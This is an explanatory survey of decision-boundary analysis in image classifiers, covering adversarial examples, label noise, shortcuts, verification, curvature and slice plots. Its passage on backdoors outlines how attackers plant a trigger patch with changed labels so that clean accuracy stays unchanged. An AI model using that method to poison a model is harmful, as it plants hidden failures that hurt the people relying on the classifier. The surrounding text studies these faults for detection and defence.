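# Decision-boundary analysis: finding defects in trained classifiers and tracking boundaries during training

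## What a decision boundary is and what can be wrong with it

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The boundary divides all possible inputs into decision regions, one for each class, and a region may consist of several separate pieces. Together, the boundary and the class of each region determine every prediction the classifier makes. Decision-boundary analysis measures or draws the boundary, during or after training, to find faults that a count of right and wrong answers can miss.

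### Logits, training and test data

Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. An image enters the network as a list of numbers, a series of layers transforms the list, and the last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the decision boundary is the same for logits and probabilities.

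The layers contain adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, which start at random values. A training program runs labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the labels. It then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the classifier saved during training, which lets researchers compare different stages. For example, *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) examines networks after epochs 1, 3, 10 and 30.

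The usual measure of a classifier's quality is its test accuracy, the share of labelled examples kept out of training that it classifies correctly. Accuracy on the training examples is a poor substitute. In *Coloring black boxes*, an early paper on visualizing network decisions, Duch trained small networks to identify three varieties of wine from 13 chemical measurements. Two of the networks made no errors on the training data, but one did markedly worse than the other on new samples.

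### Where two classes meet

Write fᵢ(x) for the logit of class i at input x. The boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs that satisfy two conditions:

- the two logits are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x);
- no other class scores higher, so fᵢ(x) ≥ fₖ(x) for every other class k.

The full decision boundary is the union of these sets over all pairs of classes. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it the same way, as the set of inputs where at least two classes share the highest probability.

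A classifier with two inputs, x and y, and three classes shows why the definition needs its second condition. Let the logits be x for class A, y for class B and 0 for class C. A and B tie everywhere on the line x = y. Where x and y are both positive, that tie is a real boundary, since a small step to one side gives A and a small step to the other gives B. At (-1, -1), A and B still tie, but C has the highest logit, and a small step in any direction leaves the prediction at C. The true boundary therefore consists of three half-lines that meet at (0, 0): the upper half of x = y between A and B, the lower half of the vertical axis between A and C, and the left half of the horizontal axis between B and C.

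Some papers leave out the second condition. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes by equal logits alone, whereas *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) states that a tie below the top score is not an active boundary. This can greatly change a measured distance. In the example above, the point (-1, -1.1) is about 0.07 from the line x = y but 1 from the nearest place where the prediction changes. The shorter definition is enough for a search that starts at an input and moves outwards until another class first ties with the predicted class, because the predicted class has the highest score until then. Paiton and colleagues mostly search this way, starting from correctly classified images.

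Another definition, from *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026), includes the second condition. It counts an input as part of the boundary between classes i and j if an arbitrarily small change to the input can switch the prediction between those two classes.

### Why nobody can simply look at it

Setting two logits equal removes one degree of freedom, so with n inputs the boundary has n - 1 dimensions. It is a curve with two inputs and a surface with three. In the two-class case, the boundary has n - 1 dimensions with probability 1 if the network's units are smooth and training starts from random weights (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026, *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*). Other networks can be exceptions, because two logits may be equal over a whole patch of inputs.

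For images, n is large. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n is 3,072 and the boundary has 3,071 dimensions. Such a boundary cannot be mapped by brute force. Burfitt and colleagues point out that a grid with 100 points along each axis needs 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100ⁿ in n dimensions, which for CIFAR-10 is a 1 followed by 6,144 zeros. Researchers therefore measure the boundary near chosen inputs, take flat slices through it, or project a whole data set into two dimensions. Each of these methods shows only part of the boundary or distorts it.

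The shape of a decision boundary depends on the space in which it is examined. Input space contains all possible inputs and has one dimension for each pixel or feature. A representation is the vector of numbers that the network computes from an input at one of its inner layers, and representation space is the space of such vectors. In a typical network, the logits are a weighted sum of the last representation plus a constant. Liang and colleagues use this to show that the boundary between two classes in that layer's representation space satisfies a single linear equation, so the decision boundary there consists of flat pieces. In input space, the same boundary is the set of all inputs whose representations lie on those pieces. It can be strongly curved because the earlier layers bend and stretch the space.

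A straight, well-separated boundary in representation space is not evidence that the boundary in input space is simple. Distances in input space also can't be inferred from distances in representation space. Multiplying every number in the last representation by ten and dividing the weights that follow by ten would make all distances in representation space ten times larger without changing any prediction. Panahi and colleagues observe that two classifiers can have the same boundary and still deform nearby inputs in very different ways. Another advantage of input space is that it stays fixed during training, while the representation changes with the weights.

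### Defects that test accuracy can miss

Test accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each test input falls, not on how close the boundary is to that input or where it runs in areas without test inputs. It is also an average, and Duch warned that all the errors may be in one distant part of the input space. A classifier with good test accuracy can therefore still have several kinds of defect. The boundary may run too close to ordinary inputs, bend around wrong labels or follow an irrelevant feature. A decision region may be split unnecessarily, or an attacker may have planted a region. The boundary may also change from one training run to the next.

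A decision boundary can lie too close to the inputs it separates. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to move it across the boundary, so that the classifier gets it wrong. An input's boundary distance is the length of the smallest change that alters its predicted class, and for ordinary networks it is tiny. Paiton and colleagues report a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with 95.25% accuracy on unaltered images. The smallest changes they could find reduced its accuracy to 51.43% when limited to a length of 0.1 (with pixel values between 0 and 1), and to zero when limited to 0.5. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of length 0.5 would shift each colour value by little more than two of its 255 steps.

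The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 65.4% accuracy at length 0.5, but scored only 90.83% on unaltered images. The same trade-off appears in *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of classifiers under attack, where a standard network has 94.78% test accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from that ranking with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best ordinary model had 99.5% accuracy on unaltered images, so anyone choosing between the two by test accuracy would pick the ordinary one.

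**A boundary can bend around wrong labels.** Training labels include mistakes made by the people who assigned them and errors from the web pages they came from. A network trained for long enough fits these too, as *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) notes. To fit a cat labelled "dog" among other cats, the boundary has to bend around that one image. This can reduce test accuracy, but doesn't always. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), networks of five designs learned to separate cats from dogs using 4,916 clean examples and 1,228 with random labels. All five memorised the random labels completely, but their test error stayed close to the lowest value it had reached. A plausible reason is that the bends were too narrow to contain many test images.

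*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) provides counter-cases in simpler networks trained for 200 epochs. With a fifth of the training labels corrupted, the network at epoch 5 still gave the true class for 96.3% of the mislabelled examples. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6 and had declined by the end of training, when the networks had memorised 96 to 98% of the wrong labels. But the test labels there were clean. When the same annotators label the training and test sets, a classifier that copies their habitual mistakes has those mistakes scored as correct.

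A decision boundary can follow an irrelevant feature, commonly called a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) gives the standard definition of a shortcut as a feature that yields high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the data shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how training produces one. If, say, most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the classifier can label most of them correctly and confidently from the grass alone. The loss on those pictures then levels off, so further training does little to make the classifier use the animal's shape.

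Test data from the same source contain the same grass, so accuracy stays high. Exposing the fault requires separating the feature from the class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set, then put the same patch on test pictures of ships. As the share of patched dogs grew, the network recognised fewer ships with the patch and fewer dogs without it. An audio experiment, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), shows that the defect can even improve results on an ordinary test. On test recordings with an irrelevant background sound, models trained with that background found more of the target sounds than cleanly trained models did, for four of the five target classes.

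A class's region can be split into needless pieces, which is called **fragmentation**. A small island of "truck" inside the region for "dog" does not lower test accuracy unless a test image falls inside it. Adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to a dog image makes the classifier label it "truck", are not proof of fragmentation, because the truck region can come very close to the image and still be connected. Swaminathan and Akgün tested for holes in six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. For each class in each classifier, they joined four images into a loop that stayed inside the class's region, then tried to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the region. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, checking sampled points at a resolution of half a brightness step per pixel. The same procedure correctly failed on an artificial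 region with a known hole, provided that the hole was not smaller than the resolution. This is fairly strong evidence against gross fragmentation around real images, but one loop per class cannot exclude small islands elsewhere. Fragments that appear in a picture of the regions may also be artifacts of the drawing method.

A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by an attacker through training, that assigns a chosen class to any input with a chosen pattern. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the attackers in the original 2017 attack added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to the target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The backdoor affects a region of input space that ordinary inputs never enter, so ordinary tests miss it. NIST contrasts backdoors with poisoning that degrades a classifier on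 all inputs, which standard performance measures usually reveal.

Researchers therefore report two measures, both defined in *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without the pattern, and attack success rate is the share of inputs with the pattern that set off the backdoor. In the experiments of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), which used very small models, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged. With 1% of a synthetic training set poisoned, clean accuracy stayed at 93%, while the attack success rate rose from 8% for a faint pattern to 70% for a pattern five times as strong.

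The same training procedure yields a different boundary each time because the starting weights, and usually the order of the examples, are random. Two networks that each score 95% can disagree on as many as 10% of test inputs if they make errors on different inputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that models with similar performance may rely on different features, and that the starting weights often produced the greater disagreement between predictions.

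Paiton and colleagues trained networks from five random starts on handwritten digits. They found that a single image's distance to the boundary varied less between runs than distances varied between images within one run. The typical distance can therefore be stable even though the class assigned to an input near the boundary changes between runs. If a patient's scan lies near the boundary, the diagnosis may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

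## Distance, curvature and volume of the boundary

Researchers can measure signs of several of these defects in input space without plotting the boundary. They measure its distance from an input, its curvature and how much of it lies near the data. They compute both distance and curvature from the score difference F(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x), where fᵢ and fⱼ are the logits of the predicted class i and a rival class j. F is positive at the input and zero where the two logits are equal.

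### The distance formula

Suppose first that F is linear. Its gradient ∇F is the vector of its slopes along the input coordinates. The gradient points in the direction in which F rises fastest, and its length ‖∇F‖ is the slope in that direction. The shortest way to bring F down to zero is to move straight against the gradient, so

distance = |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖.

If F = 3x + 4y − 5, then at the point (3, 4), F = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The gradient is (3, 4) and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), where F = 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. With more than two classes, the boundary distance is the smallest of the distances calculated for each rival class.

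In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, so the formula gives only an estimate, which is sometimes very poor. For example, F = x and F = tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, are both zero only at x = 0. At x = 3, the formula gives the correct distance of 3 for F = x. But tanh(x) has a value of 0.995 and a slope of only 0.0099 there, so the formula gives a distance of about 101.

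*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) takes the step given by the formula, recalculates the scores and gradients at the new point, and repeats this until the class changes. For F = x² − 1 and a start at x = 3, the first estimate of the distance to the boundary is 8/6, or about 1.33, although the true distance is 2. The search moves to 1.67, then to 1.13 and then to 1.008, approaching the boundary at 1. Lengthening the total change by 2% then moves the input across. The search is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that crosses the boundary.

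DeepFool found much smaller changes than the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the one-step method needed changes averaging 4.7% of the image's length as a vector, while DeepFool needed 0.19%. Anyone relying on the one-step method would have placed the boundary about 25 times too far away. Part of the gap arises because the one-step method limits the change to each pixel, while these percentages measure the overall length of the change.

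### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

The length of the change made by a successful attack is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, because a better search might succeed. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that attacks cannot show that their upper bounds are tight, and that lower bounds have to come from verification.

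A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input within a given range changes class. Many verifiers work layer by layer, calculating limits on each unit's output that hold for every input in a box around the original. In the linear example, let x and y each vary by up to 1 around (3, 4). F is then at least 3·2 + 4·3 − 5 = 13, so the class is the same throughout the box. The same argument works for any variation below 20/7, or about 2.86. This is also a distance to the boundary, but it is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, so it is not comparable with the distance of 4 found above.

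The bounds tend to get looser with each layer of a deep network. If the lower bound on F is negative, the verifier has failed to rule out an adversarial example, but it has not found one. It can then split the problem into smaller cases and bound each separately, which is called branch and bound.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma, 2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which eventually return a definite yes or no, from incomplete ones, which accept looser bounds to save time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes that, given enough time, a complete verifier produces either an adversarial example or a certificate for every input. Running it at different radii would therefore narrow down the exact distance to the boundary. But *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that the exact problem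 is NP-hard, so the time every known method needs can grow extremely fast with the size of the network.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,618 problems on 553 networks from an annual competition. The networks for CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, and the verifiers had about 100 seconds per problem on average. The largest image classifier has 138 million weights, but the vision transformers, a newer type of network, have fewer than 80,000 weights.

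Proofs become uncertain very close to the boundary because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while networks run in rounded arithmetic. Two programs can therefore assign different classes to an input almost on the boundary. To handle this, the competition organisers ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed software version. If the network's output on a counterexample missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still earned its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline verdicts, though now reproducible, still depend on the software.

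Randomised smoothing obtains a lower bound in a different way. It builds a new classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the original network predicts most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within the radius

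R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which classifies 100,000 noisy copies and computes a conservative lower limit for p_A. The procedure abstains if that limit is not above one half, and otherwise has a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the limit for p_A is only about 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, however far away the boundary is.

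The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes the radius as a lower bound on the smallest adversarial change to an input that would alter that classifier's prediction. The original network's boundary may be much closer to the input, so a developer who certifies the smoothed version but deploys the original has no guarantee.

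### Distance in many directions at once

One short distance leaves open whether the boundary is close in a single unlucky direction or in many. Paiton and colleagues addressed this by looking for the shortest change that makes a network misclassify an image, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on. At each stage an optimisation program minimises

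1 / (cross-entropy loss) + κ · (length of the change).

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class, so the first term shrinks as the true class becomes less likely. The program adjusts the constant κ by trial and error. Every pixel must stay between 0 and 1.

Two earlier studies, by Tramèr and colleagues (2017) and He and colleagues (2018), chose perpendicular directions and then clipped pixel values to the valid range, which changed the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated both procedures on 100 images of handwritten digits, they found that no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular.

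The directions found for an image span a flat subspace around it. To measure the distance to the boundary between these axes, the researchers drew 100 random directions inside the subspace and located the boundary along each by binary search. The search starts with one point that has the original class and a farther point that has another. It repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends differ in class. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search may find a later crossing instead of the first, so these distances, like the axis distances, are upper bounds.

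The main experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. There were two architectures from the widely used ResNet family, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. The search stopped after 50 directions per image. For ten of these directions, the paper gives each network's accuracy when changes have a limited length. Converted into counts, those accuracies show for how many of the 100 images the search found a boundary within the limit:

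| Limit on length | Normal training, 1st direction | Normal training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the normally trained network, the boundary was almost as close in the tenth direction as in the first. Distances kept growing up to the fiftieth direction, but more and more slowly. The changes needed to reach the boundary became visible at around the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the fiftieth for the normal one. Between these directions, the boundary was usually close too, but occasionally much farther away.

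Adversarial training affected the distance to the boundary far more than architecture did. The two normally trained networks had very similar distances, although they differ in size and accuracy. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the larger one had the more distant boundary, which is consistent with its better accuracy under attack.

Paiton and colleagues still found a nearby boundary in random directions across whole subspaces, which fits the view that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions. These results count against two older explanations. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples are isolated, and Yu and colleagues suggested in 2019 that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. If either were right, a modest change of direction should usually miss the nearby boundary.

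The evidence is good for the subspaces searched, but these cover 50 of 3,072 dimensions, and 100 random directions could miss narrow gaps. The distances also exclude every direction that left the valid pixel range before reaching the boundary. In some subspaces, only about 40% of the sampled directions remained for the normally trained network and about 60% for the adversarially trained one. The problem was worse on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the test images. In six-dimensional subspaces of the normal network, about 90% of random directions left the valid range before reaching the boundary.

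The same searches show which classes lie nearby. For each original class, entropy measures how evenly the 50 directions spread over other classes. It is zero if all directions lead to one class and rises as they spread out. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes, including deer, where it went from 1.41 to 1.98. It fell for birds, from 1.72 to 1.59, and for ships, from 1.74 to 1.39.

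The larger architecture gave a weaker result, with increases for six classes and decreases for cars, birds, cats and ships. Several of these changes were only a few hundredths, too small to mean much with ten images per class. Paiton and colleagues conclude that after adversarial training, the classes near an image are a less reliable guide to which classes resemble it. This matters when using neighbouring classes to infer what the network confuses, but the pattern is too uneven to predict the effect for a particular class.

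### Curvature

A boundary can be close to an image because a nearly flat part of it passes nearby or because it bends towards the image. Curvature distinguishes these two cases. The gradient of F at a boundary point gives the normal, the direction at right angles to the surface. The normal stays the same along a flat boundary and turns along a curved one. The shape operator is the linear map that assigns to each direction along the boundary the rate at which the normal turns as one moves in that direction.

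The eigenvalues of the shape operator are the principal curvatures, and its eigenvectors are their directions. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. The curvature along a unit vector u tangent to the boundary is, up to sign, uᵀHu / ‖∇F‖, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. For example, a circle of radius 2 is the boundary of F = x² + y² − 4. On this circle, uᵀHu = 2 and ‖∇F‖ = 4, so the curvature is 1/2, the reciprocal of the radius.

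Curvature depends on second derivatives, so computing it requires a network with smooth units. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of linear pieces, so its boundary consists of flat facets that meet at creases. The curvature is zero on every facet and undefined at every crease, even if the boundary as a whole bends sharply.

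Paiton and colleagues therefore trained separate networks with exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the flat part of ReLU with the curve eˣ − 1. They call these units twice differentiable, although the second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at an input of exactly zero, which rarely occurs. The replacement had little effect on accuracy, with or without attacks. However, they measured curvature only in the ELU networks and left ReLU networks for later work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier dealt with the same difficulty by comparing gradients at nearby points.

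For the detailed analysis, Paiton and colleagues used 50 of the images and ten directions for each. Every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative curvatures, so the surface bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, like a saddle. The average curvature was greater at the nearby points that attacks find than at points between two test images. The boundary also bent much more within the subspaces of closest directions than within random subspaces. Adversarial training flattened the boundary at both kinds of point, most of all at those near the images. A smaller check on the larger architecture, with ten images and eight directions, gave similar profiles.

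The paper also argues that earlier curvature formulas are wrong. It tests them on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal one divided by the radius. This criticism is too harsh for the formula from Poole and colleagues (2016), which is correct on these spheres except that it returns n values instead of n − 1, and the extra value is zero. The reported errors are exactly what this extra zero would produce. For example, the correct curvature of a circle of radius 0.1 is 10, and the values 10 and 0 have an average error of 5, the figure in the paper. The formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, as printed, has much larger errors because it does not scale the gradient to length 1.

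### Volume and thickness

Distance and curvature describe the boundary at chosen points, while boundary volume measures how much boundary a region contains. This volume is the length of a curve in two dimensions, the area of a surface in three, and the corresponding quantity in higher dimensions. A winding boundary between the classes has more volume than a direct one.

Burfitt and colleagues estimate the boundary's volume from the volume of a thin tube around it, the set of all points within a small distance ε of the boundary. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 shows that, for small ε, the tube's volume is about 2ε times the boundary's volume, and that curvature affects only the terms with higher powers of ε. For instance, a sphere of radius 1 has an area of 12.57, so with ε = 0.1 the approximation gives a tube volume of 2.513. The exact value is 2.522.

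To estimate how much of a region the tube fills, the researchers draw 100,000 random points from the region and attack each with changes of at most ε. The estimate is the share of points whose class the attack changes. The sampling error depends on the number of points, not the number of dimensions, so the method is practical for images. If the true share is 10%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points.

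The attack is the fast gradient sign method, which is quick but can miss a nearby boundary, so the estimate is in principle a lower bound. The attack also limits the largest change to any pixel instead of the overall length of the perturbation. Burfitt and colleagues prove that in high dimensions the two kinds of distance to a randomly oriented flat boundary differ by an almost constant factor, so this choice rescales all volumes alike and does not affect comparisons between them. A more serious problem is that after long training, the gradients far from the boundary can become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The attack then fails, and the boundary appears smaller than it is.

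Estimates over all possible images were too noisy to be useful, so the results concern two smaller regions. One consists of small boxes around the training images, and the other of boxes around boundary points between images of different classes. The researchers find these points by repeatedly halving the straight line between two such images.

Burfitt and colleagues varied dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to discourage a network from memorising its examples. They applied it to the last hidden layer, with probabilities from 0 to 0.5, and trained ten networks at each setting. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Some networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image, and others were fully connected, without this built-in structure.

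In the convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the volume was lowest at a rate of around 0.3, and accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.4. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. The claim in the paper's abstract that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy therefore holds only roughly near the training images and does not hold between classes.

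The fully connected networks showed no common pattern. On MNIST, the volume near the training images was again lowest close to where accuracy was best. The volume between classes fell as dropout increased under one training algorithm and rose under another. On Fashion-MNIST, the volume near the images fell throughout, and accuracy was best where the volume between classes was highest. On CIFAR-10, three small peaks in accuracy coincided with three dips in the volume between classes, but the measurements were noisy.

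Burfitt and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the best accuracy occurs near a turning point of one of the two volumes. This rule is hard to contradict because it accepts either a high or a low point of either volume, and it would not help anyone choose a network without test data. They explain the difference by saying that convolutional networks suit images and fully connected ones do not. This is plausible, since sharing filters across the image rules out many irregular functions, but three data sets are too few to establish it. In most of the experiments the number of training epochs also rose with the dropout rate, so the effects of dropout and longer training are hard to separate.

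Yang and colleagues introduced an older measure, boundary thickness, in 2020. Burfitt and colleagues describe it as the average distance between level sets of the network's output for two classes. They say it can be estimated by random sampling and tracks robustness to attack. Thickness is the width of the band in which the output passes from one class to the other. Unlike distance, curvature and volume, it can differ between two classifiers with the same boundary. If the probability of a class climbs from 25% to 75% over a distance of 1.1 in one classifier and 0.11 in another, the second has a band a tenth as thick, even if both switch class at the same inputs.

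### Sensitivity as a stand-in for the boundary

If the output changes quickly near the boundary, finding where the output is most sensitive to the input may locate the boundary. Sensitivity is the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input, for very small changes. It takes little compute to calculate, and several earlier studies had observed high values near class boundaries. Panahi and colleagues worked out when this method is valid. They analyse the logarithm of the sensitivity divided by the number of layers, which has its peaks in the same places.

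Their simplest case has two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points with standard deviation σ. The centres are a distance D apart. The best possible boundary is the line or plane halfway between the centres, and at a signed distance r from it the ideal probability of the second class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αr)), with α = D/σ².

The sensitivity of this probability is α·p·(1 − p). It is greatest where p = 1/2, which is exactly the boundary, and its peak is α/4. The logit that cross-entropy training ideally produces is αr, a straight line with the same slope everywhere. For centres 2 apart and σ = 1, α is 2 and the values are:

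| Distance r from the boundary | Probability p | Sensitivity of p | Logit | Sensitivity of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.210 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.035 | 4 | 2 |

For the same classifier, a map of the probability's sensitivity would show a ridge along the boundary, while a map of the logit's sensitivity would be blank. In a test on 20,000 random points, the sensitivity of a small network's learned probability peaked at 0.507, close to the theoretical 0.5.

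The ideal logit also depends on the training loss. If the network instead learns to output −1 and 1 by minimising squared error, the ideal logit is tanh(αr/2). The boundary stays in the same place, but the logit's sensitivity now peaks there. The distance formula works better with cross-entropy, because it is exact for the linear logit that this loss produces. With squared error and α = 2, the logit is tanh(r), for which the formula gave 101 instead of the true distance of 3.

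With three or more classes even the probabilities can mislead. Panahi and colleagues place three Gaussian classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two of them, those two classes have equal probability a and the third has 1 − 2a. Near the point where all three regions meet, a is close to 1/3, and far from that point it approaches 1/2. Whether the sensitivity rises or falls as one steps off the boundary depends on the sign of

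ψ = 1 − 6a + 3b²/(a − b), with b = 1 − 2a.

At a = 0.40, b is 0.20 and ψ is −0.8, so the boundary is a ridge of high sensitivity. At a = 0.35, b is 0.30 and ψ is 4.3, so the boundary is a valley. The change occurs at a ≈ 0.379, and a trained network reproduced both patterns. A search for sensitivity peaks would miss the part of the boundary closest to the meeting point, where three classes compete and a wrong prediction is especially likely. The direction of greatest sensitivity remains reliable in this model because it points straight across the boundary in both cases.

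A hidden layer can react strongly to features that the final layer ignores, so its representation can be more sensitive away from the decision boundary than on it. In one constructed example, the sensitivity of the representation is 1.01 on the boundary and 2.04 at a distance of 1 from it. In a small network trained on two interlocking crescents of points, the representation was more sensitive at the test point than at the nearest place on the boundary for 19.2% of the 4,813 test points examined.

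Panahi and colleagues reduced that share to 0.12% by training the network further with extra penalties, one of which discouraged changes to the logits so that the boundary would stay in place. They also report improved robustness, based on a median distance estimate |F|/‖∇F‖ of 2.18, against 0.95 for a copy without the penalties. But a boundary that stays in place does not get farther from the data, so much of the increase may come from a logit that levels off away from the boundary, which also inflated the estimate for tanh. Attacking both networks would have given upper bounds on the real distances and helped to test this explanation.

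## Flat slices through input space

Distance, curvature and volume describe the boundary with numbers but do not show its shape. A slice, which is a flat two-dimensional cut through input space, shows that shape where the cut meets the boundary. To make one, researchers choose a plane, run the classifier on a grid of points in it and colour each point by its predicted class. The boundary lies where the colour changes.

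### The plane through three inputs

Any three inputs A, B and C that do not lie on one line define a plane. Every point on it has the form

P = A + s(B − A) + t(C − A),

where s and t can be any numbers. Take A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). Then B − A = (−1, 1, 0) and C − A = (−1, 0, 1), so P = (1 − s − t, s, t). Setting s = t = 0 gives A, s = 1 with t = 0 gives B, and s = t = 1/3 gives the centre of the triangle, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The three coordinates always add up to 1, which is the equation of this plane.

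The plot's axes must represent perpendicular directions in input space to avoid distortion, but B − A and C − A meet at 60 degrees. We therefore keep B − A as the first axis and subtract from C − A its component along B − A, which is half of B − A. This gives (−1/2, −1/2, 1) as the second axis. On the page, A is at (0, 0), B at (1.41, 0) and C at (0.71, 1.22), so all three sides of the triangle are 1.41 long, as in input space. Plotting s and t at right angles would make the side from B to C look 41% longer than the other two.

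The arithmetic is the same for CIFAR-10 images, except that each point has 3,072 coordinates instead of three. A grid of 50 by 50 points requires running the classifier 2,500 times, which takes little compute for most networks.

Paiton and colleagues prefer slices to projections because a slice preserves the distances between its points, while a projection can put two distant inputs on the same spot. But the distance from an image to the nearest boundary on a slice is only an upper bound on its true distance to the boundary, because the closest part of the boundary usually lies off the slice. For a flat boundary near a CIFAR-10 image, half of all randomly oriented slices through the image show the boundary at least 47 times farther away than it is. A boundary 0.1 from the image would appear at a distance of 4.7 or more in those slices, so the image can appear to be in the middle of a wide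 region when a tiny change would alter its class.

Most of a slice also consists of inputs that no camera would produce. Every point inside the triangle is a weighted average of the three corners. If the corners are photographs of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the centre is all three overlaid, each at a third of its strength. Outside the triangle, at least one weight is negative. In the example, s = t = −0.1 gives (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which is not a valid image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Paiton and colleagues shade such areas in their pictures.

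A slice can also make a connected region look fragmented. Cutting a horseshoe across both arms exposes two separate patches, although the horseshoe is one piece. Similarly, two separate "dog" patches on a slice may belong to one region that joins up outside the plane. However, if two points lie in one unbroken patch on the slice, they are also connected in input space, provided that the grid is fine enough to exclude gaps.

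### Comparing training runs and architectures

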